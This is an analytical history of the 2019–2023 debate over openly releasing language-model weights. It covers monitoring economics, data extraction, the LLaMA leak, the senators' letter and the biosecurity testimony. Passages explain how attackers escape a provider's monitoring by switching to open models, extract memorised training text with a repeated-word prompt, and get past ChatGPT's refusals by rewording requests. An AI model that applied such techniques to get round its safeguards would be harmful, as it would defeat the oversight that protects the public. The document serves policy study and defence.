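Monitoring protects the public only if the people it catches have no alternative to the monitored model. Musser (2023) tried to quantify this in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*. Using press reports about pay and workloads at Russian troll farms, Musser estimated that a human-written post cost an average of about 44 cents in wages.

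Suppose a worker can prompt the model and check its posts four times as fast as writing them. Each post then costs 11 cents in wages and about 1 cent in computing. If half the posts are usable, each usable one costs 24 cents, about 45% less than a post the worker writes. Roughly, a model saves money if the speedup is greater than the number of posts the worker has to read to find a usable one. Musser tried speedups between twofold and tenfold and found that, on average, a model began to save money once a quarter of its posts were usable. If three quarters were usable, the model could save a propagandist more than $3 million over 10 million posts.

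OpenAI had left this question open in 2019. Even an unreliable model is worth having, because checking a post is much quicker than writing one. The estimate leaves out the cost of running fake accounts and finding an audience, which Musser thinks may be higher than the cost of writing.

Musser then considered a company that monitors its model and blocks the accounts it catches. A worker loses between half an hour and two hours setting up a new account after each block. The monitoring barely matters if the company catches fewer than one post in a thousand. If it catches one in ten, the propagandist saves no money compared with writing by hand, whereas without monitoring the model could save up to about $3.5 million over 10 million posts.

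If an open model works 90% as well, the propagandist will switch to it once monitoring costs more than switching. Monitoring can then add less than $250,000 to the cost of a campaign of the same size. These estimates are rough and have wide ranges, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact figures. A developer's monitoring can't cost an attacker more than switching to the next best option would. OpenAI's controls were therefore worth more in 2020, when nobody had published a model close to GPT-3, than after public models improved.

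### Toxic text and bias

Google gave different reasons for keeping its chatbots inside the company. In January 2020, *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (Adiwardana and Luong, 2020) introduced Meena. 9to5Google (2020) reported that Google did not offer a public demonstration because of concerns about safety and bias. Google said it was weighing the risks and benefits of releasing the checkpoint, the file of saved weights.

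The Meena team had wanted a limited release like the one OpenAI gave GPT-2. Google's leaders refused on the grounds that Meena did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness, according to a Wall Street Journal history summarised by 9to5Google (2023). Google Research's *LaMDA* (2022) describes Meena's successor, LaMDA, whose safety goals are to avoid harming the user or reinforcing unfair bias.

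Worries about bias and offensive output concern what a model might write to someone using it honestly. Screening customers for spammers doesn't protect someone who asks an innocent question and gets a racist answer. Keeping the model inside the company does, but so would a better model or a good filter. Withholding the weights also makes bias harder to study, as Meta argued when it released OPT. Google also had a commercial reason to withhold its models, since an offensive chatbot would have embarrassed the company.

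Bias and deliberate misuse overlap in one respect: a bias that a business customer would want removed might be useful to a propagandist. CSET found that GPT-3 readily used stereotypes and racist language when asked to write messages aimed at particular groups, and that its tendency towards extreme views was less of a drawback in disinformation than in other uses.

Google became less cautious after its competitors succeeded. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, and in March 2023 Google started letting people use Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA. By then, Google's earlier decision looked as if it had helped a competitor, as the title of Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* suggests. Google still kept the weights, having decided that the risk of offensive answers was acceptable in a product it controlled.

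### Memorised personal data

Models can also reveal personal details from their training text, as *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) showed with GPT-2. The model had memorized some documents, even though on average it predicted unfamiliar text almost as well as the text it had trained on. Because that average difference was so small, many researchers had assumed that a model trained on so much text would not memorize any one document.

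The researchers had GPT-2 generate a large amount of text, then looked for passages to which it assigned unusually high probability. One of their checks used an ordinary file-compression program. Repetitive text compresses well, so a passage that compresses badly but is very predictable to GPT-2 was probably in its training data. They tried 18 combinations of methods for generating and sorting the text, and picked 100 passages from each. OpenAI compared the 1,800 passages with the training data and confirmed that 604 were memorised. In the best combination, 67 of the 100 were memorised.

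Most of these were harmless, such as news headlines and software licences. But 46 named people who were not in the news, and 16 contained contact details for private individuals. GPT-2 also reproduced the usernames of six people from a chat log that appeared in only one training document. Larger models memorized more. When tested on web links repeated within a single page, the full GPT-2 reproduced every link that appeared at least 33 times, the medium version about half of them, and the smallest none.

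Extracting GPT-2's training text did limited damage because the text was already public, although some pages had since disappeared from the web. The same attack on a model trained on private email would be far more worrying. However, this risk is a poor reason to prefer hosted access to open weights, because the attack doesn't require the weights. Carlini and colleagues only needed to send GPT-2 text and see its output and the probabilities it assigned. They also found a memorised passage among GPT-3 samples that OpenAI had published. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) later reported that ChatGPT also output training text after researchers asked it to repeat a word over and over.

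Hosting still helps after somebody discovers that a model leaks training data, because the company can block the attack or replace the model. Before that, the best protection is to remove personal details and repeated passages from that data, which a developer can do whether or not it plans to publish the weights. Carlini and colleagues recommended this but warned that it would always miss some private data.

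### GPT-4 and the end of open publication at OpenAI

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 to API customers and paying users of ChatGPT. It had published the sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3 and explained how it trained them, but its technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method. OpenAI gave competition and safety as the reasons.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founder, explained the decision to The Verge the following day. He said that competition was the more important reason for the moment, since GPT-4 had taken a great deal of work and many companies wanted to build the same thing, but that safety would matter more as models became more powerful. He also said OpenAI had been wrong to share its work openly in the past, because publishing artificial general intelligence made no sense if it was eventually going to be extremely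 powerful.

Keeping the method secret probably delays imitators more than withholding only the weights, which fits EleutherAI's complaint about the GPT-3 paper. Other companies could still see from GPT-4 what was possible, but they now had to work out more of the details themselves.

By 2023, the safety argument was much less specific than OpenAI's 2019 list of misuses. Sutskever said that people would one day find it easy to do great harm with such models, but he didn't specify the harm or the model. No survey or forum search could have disproved this at the time. It was also an argument for permanent secrecy, since models would only get more powerful.

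OpenAI later reconsidered its secrecy. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek narrowed OpenAI's lead with a model that anyone could download. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then said the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open-sourcing its technology. Models were far more powerful by then, which by Sutskever's reasoning should have made OpenAI even less willing to publish. But competition, which had been a reason for secrecy in 2023, was now a reason to release something.

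## February to June 2023: the LLaMA leak and the senators' letter

While OpenAI was publishing less with each model, Meta was giving weights to researchers who applied for them. It shared OPT-175B that way in 2022 and offered its next model, LLaMA, on similar terms on 24 February 2023. A week later, LLaMA's weights leaked and anyone could download them. The Decoder noted that the leak came almost exactly four years after OpenAI voiced its worries about GPT-2. The leak revived many of the same fears, and in June two US senators raised similar ones in a letter to Meta.

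### A small model that matched GPT-3

LLaMA is a family of four models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) set out in *LLaMA* to make models that needed less computing to run, even if they needed more to train. A small model trained on far more text can match a larger one, and it uses less computing each time somebody runs it. The team trained the two smaller models on 1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and the two larger ones on 1.4 trillion, all from public sources such as web pages, Wikipedia, books and computer code.

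The 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA beat GPT-3 on most tests with less than a tenth as many parameters, and it ran on a single graphics processor. One measure of the differences is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Parameters | MMLU score | Who could have the weights in February 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 20 billion | 33.6% | Anyone |
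| LLaMA-7B | 7 billion | 35.1% | Researchers approved by Meta |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 43.9% | OpenAI and Microsoft |
| LLaMA-13B | 13 billion | 46.9% | Researchers approved by Meta |
| LLaMA-65B | 65 billion | 63.4% | Researchers approved by Meta |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 69.3% | Google |

Few outsiders could have trained the largest LLaMA. Its final training run took 2,048 high-end processors about three weeks, or roughly a million processor-hours. Renting one such processor cost a few dollars an hour, according to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*, so the run alone would have cost a few million dollars.

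In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta gave much the same reasons for sharing the models as it had for OPT-175B. It said limited access slowed research on problems such as bias and toxic output. Meta again took applications case by case and allowed only non-commercial research. It said these terms were meant to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse", but did not specify what misuse.

### The torrent

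On 3 March a 4chan user posted a torrent of the LLaMA weights. People who download a torrent get pieces of the file from one another, so there is no central copy to delete. *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment* (Willison, 2023) reports that somebody then asked Meta to add the download link to its public code page for LLaMA. Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, compared the leaked files with Meta's official ones for The Verge and found that they matched.

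Meta did not deny the leak. It told Vice (*Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*) that some people had tried to get around the approval process, and that it still thought its release strategy balanced responsibility with openness. It told Fortune (2023) that it would not give up its open research practices. Meanwhile, it sent copyright takedown requests to websites where people had posted the weights, but these had no effect on the torrent.

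A leak was likely. *The LLaMA is out of the bag*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, discussed it. Replying to a colleague under the article, one of them wrote that thousands of people had access and that many in the field regarded closed models as an injustice. If, for example, 2,000 people have the weights and each has a one in a thousand chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is about 86%. Meta had not published the number of people it approved, so the real odds are unknown.

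*Runaway LLaMA* observes that after the leak, the licence would still restrict careful researchers but not wrongdoers, who would use the leaked copy. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who usually advocates open release, told The Verge that the leak would probably damage trust between companies and academics and make people less willing to share models.

### What people expected to happen

Jeffrey Ladish, a cybersecurity researcher, told readers on Twitter to expect "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts" and called the release of such models a terrible idea. Willison expected spam, automated romance scams, trolling, hate speech and fake news, and worried most about programs that would radicalise people automatically. Companies such as OpenAI had provided limited protection by controlling how people used their models, but those controls did not apply to anyone running LLaMA at home.

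Narayanan and Kapoor were sceptical, because models only slightly weaker than LLaMA, such as GPT-J, had been public for years and they knew of no documented malicious use except for a research study. They knew of students cheating on homework, bots flooding a science fiction magazine with stories, and spam in search results, but did not count these as malicious because the people responsible wanted to save time or make money, not to harm anyone.

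The argument depends heavily on that definition. A year earlier, OpenAI had reported stopping hundreds of people from misusing GPT-3, including some who were promoting dubious medical products. It is debatable whether such spammers intend harm, but people who buy a useless medicine are worse off either way. Narayanan and Kapoor had a stronger argument when they said that nobody had described a large malicious campaign, and that harm on the scale people were predicting should have left some evidence.

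Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that writing text was not what held criminals back. Propagandists could already produce lies cheaply, and a fraudster's main problem was finding the few people who would fall for a scam. They cited a well-known paper in which Cormac Herley argues that some scammers make their emails implausible on purpose so that only gullible people reply. They later added a correction after Jenna Burrell, drawing on years of fieldwork, pointed out that scammers' stories had become more plausible over time, which suggests that scammers do want better writing. Narayanan and Kapoor thought the most serious threat was a model that could hold a personal conversation with each victim. Ladish had predicted something similar, so they disagreed with him mainly about whether there was evidence that it was coming.

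Unlike most participants, they said what would change their minds. If criminals began using language models in real attacks, or if open models enabled more such misuse than ChatGPT already did, that would count against open release. If reports of malicious use stayed rare for the next few months, they thought people should take the risk less seriously. This test works only if somebody looks for the misuse. They asked companies to publish audits of how people abused their models, and social media platforms to measure how much false information came from language models.

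Other people doubted that most criminals could run LLaMA. Biderman thought hardware would be the main obstacle, since most people did not own a machine that could run the largest version. LLaMA also had not been fine-tuned for conversation, so a user could not just ask it to write an email, but had to supply the beginning of a text that an email would naturally follow. Both obstacles shrank within ten days of the leak.

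### Laptop versions and Alpaca

On 10 March Georgi Gerganov, a developer in Bulgaria, published llama.cpp, a program for running LLaMA on a MacBook. In his original notes, which Willison quoted in 2026, Gerganov said that he had written the program in one evening and that it might not run correctly. It did run, and it relied on quantization, which means storing each weight less precisely. Using 4 bits per weight instead of 16 cuts the file to about a quarter of its size. The 7-billion-parameter model shrank from more than 13 gigabytes to 4, and the 13-billion-parameter model to just under 8. One early downloader quoted in gHacks' *Brace for impact* had needed about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory for the smallest model.

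Willison had the 13-billion-parameter model working on a laptop the next morning. By 13 March other people had run the smallest model on a phone and on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card. These were stunts, since the Raspberry Pi took ten seconds per token and would have needed about 20 minutes to write a 100-word message. The laptop version mattered more because it made setup much easier. Rethink Priorities estimated that setting up BLOOM in 2022 could take a very good computer science graduate three months. Gerganov's program let anyone who could follow written instructions on a command line run a comparable kind of model.

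In *Alpaca*, published on 13 March, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford described how they had fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA to follow instructions. They started with 175 examples of instructions and good responses written by people, then used one of OpenAI's hosted models to generate 52,000 more for less than $500. Fine-tuning on the generated examples took three hours on eight processors and cost less than $100. Five students on the team then compared Alpaca's answers with the OpenAI model's, without knowing which model had written each one. They preferred Alpaca's 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times.

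The test was weak because five authors judged their own model on short tasks, and Alpaca made elementary mistakes, such as naming the wrong capital of Tanzania. Its low cost was the more important finding, but Tatsunori Hashimoto, one of the researchers, told The Stanford Daily (*How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT*, 2023) that much of Alpaca's performance came from LLaMA and that getting a good base model was still the bottleneck. Someone with $600 and no LLaMA could not have done the same. Meta had supplied the part that cost millions when it released the weights, even though it released them only to approved researchers.

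The Stanford team named spam, fraud and disinformation as risks of Alpaca's public demonstration, a website where anyone could try the model. They filtered its output with an OpenAI tool and added a watermark, a statistical pattern in word choice that a detector can recognise. They published their data and code, and planned to publish the weights if Meta agreed. They reasoned that the training method was so simple that releasing the weights would add little risk once the method was public.

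About a week later they closed the demonstration, citing its cost and the inadequacy of its filter. Closing it over the filter was inconsistent with their plan to release the weights, which anyone could have run without one. They could have defended the plan better by arguing that a website reaches many more people than a file that takes some skill to use.

By then people had the original files, compressed copies and the instructions for making an Alpaca of their own, so there was no single thing to recall. Willison (2023), in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*, pointed out that the Alpaca project had also shown others what was possible at a given price, which no takedown request could undo. Most of the open models released over the next few months built on LLaMA, according to Schneier on Security's *Open-Source LLMs*.

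### The letter of 6 June

On 6 June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about the "leak" of LLaMA, putting the word in quotation marks. Blumenthal, a Democrat, chaired the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, and Hawley was its senior Republican. Three weeks earlier, Sam Altman of OpenAI had told the subcommittee that he agreed with calls for a new agency to regulate AI.

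The senators opened their letter with LLaMA's potential for misuse in "spam, fraud, malware, privacy violations, harassment, and other wrongdoing and harms", and added several more risks later. Their list partly overlaps with the one OpenAI gave for GPT-2.

| Harm | OpenAI, February 2019 | The senators, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Spam and phishing | Yes | Yes |
| Harassment and abuse | Yes | Yes |
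| Impersonation | Yes | Yes, through one example |
| Fake news | Yes | No |
| Fraud | Only as part of phishing | Yes |
| Malware and other cybercrime | No | Yes |
| Privacy violations | No | Yes |
| Obscene material involving children | No | Yes |
| Answers that involve self-harm | No | Yes |
| Biological weapons | No | No |

The letter barely touches on fake news, which had been the leading worry in 2019. The senators did not mention propaganda or elections, and used the word "misinformation" only when quoting Meta. Most of the misuses they listed were already crimes. The focus on crimes may have been a practical choice, because both parties oppose fraud and child abuse but disagree about what to do about false political speech, which is mostly legal in the United States. Malware was a more natural worry than in 2019 because models could by then write working code.

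In their June 2023 letter, the two senators made a full case against a release of weights but did not mention biological weapons or any other means of mass killing. Biological weapons became a central subject at a hearing of the same subcommittee the following month.

The senators also conceded that open-source software and data were an extraordinary resource for science, and that outside experts with the full model could find and fix flaws, and do research that was harder with closed systems such as GPT-4. They worried that concentrating AI in a few companies would stifle competition and entrench the largest. But they preferred centralised models "at least at this stage" of the technology.

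The senators asked Meta nine questions and wanted answers by 15 June. Several concerned the leak: how many researchers Meta had approved and by what criteria, whether it had assessed the risk that the weights would spread, and what it had done to prevent this. Others asked whether Meta had considered hosted access instead, and whether it had a rule for withholding models above a certain size or level of ability. OpenAI had never set such a threshold for GPT-2 either. The last two questions were about Meta's use of its customers' personal data.

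The senators also asked Meta how it was tracking LLaMA's use in fraud and spam aimed at people on its own platforms. Meta ran Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, so it was better placed than almost any other company to see whether Ladish's prediction was coming true.

### Where the senators' evidence came from

The senators wrote three months after the leak, about as long as Narayanan and Kapoor had suggested waiting. If criminals had begun using LLaMA on a large scale, the senators would probably have mentioned it, but most of the abuse they cited came from other systems.

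The senators wrote that people had used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make violent and sexual pictures, including fake pornography of real people. The comparison with LLaMA is fair in one respect, because anyone can download Stable Diffusion's weights. But a text model can't do the same damage to a person as fake pictures of them can.

The senators supported the point with a statistic that does not fit it, writing that such fakes "disproportionately feature women 96% of the time". The figure comes from Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that built software to detect fakes. CNN (2019) reported that Deeptrace had found 14,678 deepfake videos in June and July 2019, of which 96% were pornographic. All of the pornographic ones featured women. The count predates Stable Diffusion by three years, so it describes the use of earlier face-swapping tools. It does show that sexual abuse was the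 main use of faked video from the start, when politicians were more worried about elections.

For fraud, malware and phishing, the senators cited a report from Europol, the European Union's police agency, and wrote that people had misused ChatGPT to create malware and phishing campaigns. Europol's evidence was less direct. Riehle's *The Impact of ChatGPT on Law Enforcement* explains that Europol's experts held workshops to test how ChatGPT responded to potentially criminal requests. They found that it could help with fraud, propaganda and malicious code, and that rewording a request could defeat its safeguards. Europol described the report as an overview of "potential misuse" in a notice reprinted in the State of Hawaii's *The Criminal Use of ChatGPT* (2023). Some cybercriminals had by then experimented with using ChatGPT to write malware, and Narayanan and Kapoor's article links to examples.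 For obscene content involving children, the senators cited a Vice article about ChatGPT's answers to requests for sexual scenarios.

All of this concerned a hosted model, as the senators knew. They argued that if people could abuse a model its owner monitored, they would abuse an unmonitored one more. That is reasonable, but the same evidence also suggests that LLaMA mattered less. A fraudster who can get a phishing email from ChatGPT by rewording a request has less need of LLaMA, which wrote worse English and took more effort to run. Which effect is larger depends on how often ChatGPT refused and how quickly OpenAI closed accounts, and the senators had no figures for either.

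In the first of the senators' three main examples from LLaMA itself, someone asked for a note "pretending to be someone's son asking for money". ChatGPT refused and LLaMA wrote it. The senators gave no source for this, and did not say who ran the test or on which version. They added, also without a source, that LLaMA gave answers involving self-harm, crime and antisemitism. The second claim is credible because *Runaway LLaMA* reports that users got hate speech out of BasedGPT, a chatbot that the software engineer Alfredo Ortega built on LLaMA.

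The test shows a real difference between the two models, but a begging note is a poor measure of danger because almost anyone can write one in a few minutes. The harder parts of the fraud are finding a parent, learning the child's name and collecting the money. LLaMA would help much more by writing a thousand different notes, or by keeping up a conversation after the parent replies, but the senators mentioned neither use.

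The senators' second example was that people had used LLaMA to write Tinder profiles and automate conversations on the dating app. Their source, Vice's *People Trying to Use Facebook’s Leaked AI to Improve Their Tinder Matches*, describes only a channel Ortega had set up where people could ask BasedGPT for profiles and opening lines, which they then had to paste into Tinder by hand. Ortega thought someone would soon automate this. Vice found that GPT-4, a hosted model, did the same job better. It is also unclear whether Ortega needed the leak. Vice describes the model as leaked, but according to *Runaway LLaMA*, Ortega said the download was legitimate. A stranger who mistakes a model for a person has some reason to complain, and a romance scammer could use the same method, but nobody reported that one had.

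The senators' third example was Alpaca, which they wrote that Stanford took down "over providing incorrect information and troubling responses". They cited Gizmodo's *Stanford Researchers Take Down Alpaca AI Due to ‘Hallucinations’ and Rising Costs*, which also gives cost as a reason and notes that the code and data remained online. Taori and colleagues closed only the public demonstration. They also had Meta's permission to use LLaMA, so they would have built Alpaca without the leak. If anything, the episode is an argument for hosting a model instead of releasing its weights. Stanford did not trust its filter, but it could shut down the website because the model was on its own machines.

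The senators had no example of a crime committed with LLaMA, so their objection to open weights rested on the general argument that it was easy to imagine spammers and cybercriminals using the model. They acknowledged that "the full scope of possible abuse" remained to be seen. Three months is a short time for police or security companies to trace a fraud to a particular model, so the lack of known cases does not show that there were none.

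That argument was about control. The owner of a hosted model can correct it after somebody finds a way to abuse it, but an open model "will always be available to bad actors". This was true of LLaMA regardless of any specific incidents. OpenAI made the same argument in 2019 and 2020, but neither version shows what people can do with the model that they could not do before. Losing control matters in proportion to that, and the begging note and the dating profiles suggest that for LLaMA it was not much.

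However, the leak did weaken other companies' control over their models. By Musser's reasoning, a company's monitoring can raise a propagandist's costs only up to the cost of switching to the best unmonitored model. That model was hard to run in 2022. After March 2023, a propagandist could run a compressed LLaMA on a laptop, so OpenAI's filters and account closures became less of a deterrent. The senators did not make this case against the release, although it is stronger than most of their examples.

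### Whether Meta had considered the risks

The senators accused Meta of releasing LLaMA without any meaningful risk assessment. The press release, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023), put this charge and the weak vetting of researchers ahead of any particular harm.

Touvron and colleagues had tested LLaMA for some harms. They gave the models about 100,000 openings likely to lead to toxic text and had a separate program score the continuations for toxicity from 0 to 1. The smallest model averaged 0.106 and the largest 0.128. Asking for a polite and respectful answer lowered the smallest model's score to 0.081 but raised the largest's to 0.141. On a test of stereotypes, the largest model did slightly better than GPT-3 on average but worse on religion. It gave true answers to 57% of a set of misleading questions, compared with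 28% for GPT-3. They wrote that these tests were not enough to understand the models' risks.

The senators dismissed this work as "technical measurements of bias", which was mostly fair given their concern about misuse. The tests measure what LLaMA writes for someone who isn't trying to misuse it. They don't show whether it could write a convincing phishing email, how much labour it would save a spammer, or how likely the weights were to leak. Meta published nothing for LLaMA comparable to OpenAI's reader surveys, forum monitoring and commissioned study of extremist text, all of which came before the release of the full GPT-2, a far weaker model.

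The senators went too far in writing that Meta appeared not to have "even considered the ethical implication" of the release. Meta had chosen a restrictive licence and an application process with the stated aim of preventing misuse, and it tried to have copies removed. A fairer complaint is that Meta relied on a barrier that was likely to fail and had no plan for when it did. The senators also wrongly described LLaMA as larger than earlier public models, since anyone could download BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, in 2022. LLaMA's advantages were its quality and how little hardware it needed.

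The senators asked what Meta had done in training to stop LLaMA from helping with fraud or cybercrime. Meta had released a base model, which had not been trained to refuse any requests. Refusal training would have deterred casual users, but organised fraudsters could have undone it for about what Alpaca cost to make, or less.

### Replies from researchers and businesses

VentureBeat collected several reactions to the letter, most of them hostile. Christopher Manning, who directed the Stanford AI Lab, acknowledged that people could use LLaMA for spam or disinformation, and he wanted rules and norms for everyone who builds or uses large models. But he did not consider LLaMA's release an unacceptable risk, because the model was smaller and less capable than the best closed models and not dramatically larger than open ones such as GPT-NeoX-20B.

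The leak was a bigger step for the public than parameter counts suggest. LLaMA's smallest version scored higher on MMLU than GPT-NeoX-20B with about a third as many parameters, and its largest scored almost 30 points higher than GPT-NeoX-20B. The 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Manning was right, however, that better models remained private.

Manning's second and stronger argument was that LLaMA's release had made little difference to how fast such models spread. The Technology Innovation Institute, backed by the government of the United Arab Emirates, had since published a 40-billion-parameter model that he considered even better. William Falcon, chief executive of the software company Lightning AI, asked whether the senators planned to tell the Emirates to withdraw it. By June, the Emirati model was a good reason not to expect much from restricting LLaMA.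 It is less relevant to whether Meta should have released LLaMA in February, when outsiders had nothing as good. Manning also preferred to regulate how people use the technology rather than who can have it. Fraud is already illegal, however, and such rules work only if the police can find the fraudster.

Vipul Ved Prakash confidently predicted that spammers would not use LLaMA or any other language model, because they had much cheaper ways of producing messages. Prakash had helped build a widely used anti-spam system. He also had a commercial interest in open models, as he now ran Together, a company behind a project to recreate LLaMA's training data.

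This was already too strong as a claim about all language models, since OpenAI had caught people using GPT-3 for spam. It is more plausible for mass mailings, in which one message goes to millions of people and the writing costs almost nothing per copy. But Ladish had predicted personalised messages, which a template can't produce. The computing cost was not much of an obstacle either. On the 2022 estimate for BLOOM, $240 bought 150 million words, enough for 1.5 million messages of 100 words each. A spammer would pay more than that for addresses, accounts to send from and someone to set up the model. Prakash was probably right that writing was a small part of a spammer's costs. That limits how much a model could save, but spammers might still use it if it were a cheap way to get more replies.

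Prakash also compared language models to programming languages, which are so useful that nobody restricts them, even though people use them to write malicious programs. He complained that people feared AI with almost no evidence of harm to society, and that acting on this fear would hand the technology to a few companies.

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, was less concerned with the senators' evidence than with their method. He called the letter a "nasty gram" that threatened Meta without proposing a law. He feared that politicians would next press the companies that host open models or do business with their developers, and so regulate open source without passing a rule. Lawmakers can apply such pressure, and Meta had reason to take it seriously because, as the senators reminded the company, it was under a federal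 consent decree. But Congress also has to ask questions before it can write sensible laws, and a careful developer should have been able to answer most of the questions in the letter.

Others suspected OpenAI's influence. Falcon said it almost felt as though OpenAI and Congress were working together. Steven Weber, a professor at Berkeley, compared Microsoft's position to its hostility to the free operating system Linux in the 1990s. Neither offered evidence of coordination. The senators cited OpenAI's documentation as a model for Meta, but they also warned against letting a few companies dominate AI.

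### Meta's response

Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter when VentureBeat asked. At a staff meeting that week, he said Meta was still committed to an "open science-based approach" to AI research. It is unclear whether Meta answered the nine questions in writing.

Meta moved further from what the senators wanted. The week after the letter, VentureBeat relayed a report from the technology news site The Information that Meta was working on a version of LLaMA that businesses could use. Zuckerberg had also told the podcaster Lex Fridman that LLaMA or a similar model would power AI agents for small businesses and for people who post on Meta's apps. In July, Meta released Llama 2 under a licence that allowed most commercial use, dropping the restriction to non-commercial research it had introduced in February to prevent misuse.

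## July 2023 onward: biological weapons become the main reason for restriction

The senators' June letter about LLaMA dealt mostly with fraud, malware and abuse. On 25 July 2023, Dario Amodei told the senators' subcommittee that language models might soon help people carry out biological attacks. Amodei had signed OpenAI's GPT-2 post in 2019 and now ran Anthropic, a rival company he had co-founded. Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, had mentioned similar concerns in the Senate in March, but Amodei estimated when the danger would arrive. Within a few months, the people who wanted to restrict open weights were basing their case mainly on weapons.

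### What Amodei's warning rested on

In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.* (2023), Amodei sorted the risks of AI by how soon he expected them. The short-term risks were bias, privacy, misinformation and propaganda, and the long-term risk was losing control of highly autonomous systems. He asked the senators to concentrate on the medium-term risks, two to three years away, when models might be good enough at science for people to misuse them for large-scale destruction, especially through biology. Most of what OpenAI had feared from GPT-2 fell into the short-term group, which he called important but left for the discussion at the hearing.

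Amodei said that some steps in making a biological weapon require specialist knowledge that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks, which helps keep the public safe. Anthropic had tested whether models could supply this knowledge and found that they could supply some of it, "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from these results, he saw a substantial risk that models would supply all of it within two to three years unless developers took precautions. By the end of the hearing, he had specified 2025 or 2026, with some chance of 2024.

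The day after the hearing, Anthropic outlined its tests in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023). Biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours over six months questioning a model through a private interface, without the monitoring that Anthropic applies to its public products. They sometimes got accurate, detailed answers at an expert's level, though not often in most areas, and larger models did better. Anthropic concluded that a model could speed up a wrongdoer who otherwise had only the internet, and could make some new tasks possible, but that both effects were "likely small today". It gave no figures because it considered the details too sensitive to publish, and it left for future work measuring how much faster a person gets with a model than with a search engine.

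The forecast therefore depended on extrapolation. Amodei told the senators that the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, that chips doubled in speed every one to two years, and that training methods became twice as efficient every year. Together, these rates multiply to about 6 to 20 times a year, or from 32 times over two years at the low end to 8,000 times over three at the high end. But they describe growth in training inputs, and nobody had shown how much those inputs would have to grow before a model could fill every gap in a would-be attacker's knowledge.

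Like Anthropic, the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific was investigating this risk. Its executive chair told a Senate forum in December 2023 that the firm had been running tests and controlled experiments with several model developers since February (*Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD*, 2023).

### Elections and the "Ministry of Truth"

The hearing also covered the older worries. Senator Blumenthal's first question to the witnesses was about threats to the 2024 election, according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). Amodei mentioned misinformation, deepfakes and propaganda. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, was most worried about campaigns tailored to individuals. He said somebody could give a model everything a person had posted online, ask it for disinformation aimed at that person, and do the same for a million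 people "before lunch". Senator Amy Klobuchar asked about faked videos of candidates, and about callers who imitate a granddaughter's voice and ask for money.

The witnesses mostly proposed remedies that would not change or restrict the models themselves. Amodei wanted developers to watermark their models' output and the law to require labels on it. Russell suggested putting a big red frame around any machine-made image. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI at the University of Montreal, thought social media companies should open accounts only for people who had proved their identity, ideally in person. Amodei pointed out that voice scams were already illegal and said he would favour stronger protections.

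Russell also told Blumenthal, "We're absolutely not talking about a Ministry of Truth", referring to the propaganda office in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Blumenthal later repeated the phrase. He wanted labels, watermarks or some other disclosure to counter deepfakes and impersonation, but "without censorship", because free speech was fundamental to democracy. Any stronger rule against false political text would require an official to decide what is false, which neither the senator nor the witnesses wanted.

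Bengio immediately pointed out that people who run open models can ignore a labelling law. They can also take a model that cost a hundred million dollars to train and cheaply fine-tune it to behave like an internet troll. When Blumenthal asked for solutions, Bengio proposed to "avoid releasing more of these pretrained large models", and added that governments could act because very few companies could build them. The first call at this hearing to stop releasing weights was therefore a response to fears of election trolling and deepfakes, much the same fears that OpenAI had cited for GPT-2.

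*Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, the summary of the hearing from the senator's office, opens with election security, while *Anthropic's Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023), a Bloomberg News report, opens with weapons of mass destruction.

### What the witnesses said about open release

Blumenthal turned to open models near the end. He conceded that they could be an extraordinary resource, but said people had already made a version of Stable Diffusion specifically to create sexual images of people without their consent. He recalled the letter he and Hawley had sent to Meta, and said the company had documented its safety work better for the second version of LLaMA, but that its business interests seemed to be driving its decisions.

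Bengio said he had supported open source for his whole career, but he repeated his colleague Geoffrey Hinton's question of whether anyone would allow open-source nuclear bombs if such bombs were software. He argued that as models improved, people would need less expertise in biological weapons or hacking to use them for harm. Russell compared a developer that releases weights to a company that sells enriched uranium in supermarkets. He said a printed warning not to put too much uranium in one place would not free the company from liability if somebody built a bomb.

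Amodei told the senators that the risks of the open models released so far were "relatively limited", and that he was not sure he objected to any of them. He thought small and medium-sized models could stay open because their benefits might outweigh their risks. But he worried about where larger releases were heading, and said that a developer can no longer monitor or correct a model once its weights are out. He accepted that somebody might find a way to publish weights with safeguards that are hard to remove, and said the advocates of open release should have to solve that problem.

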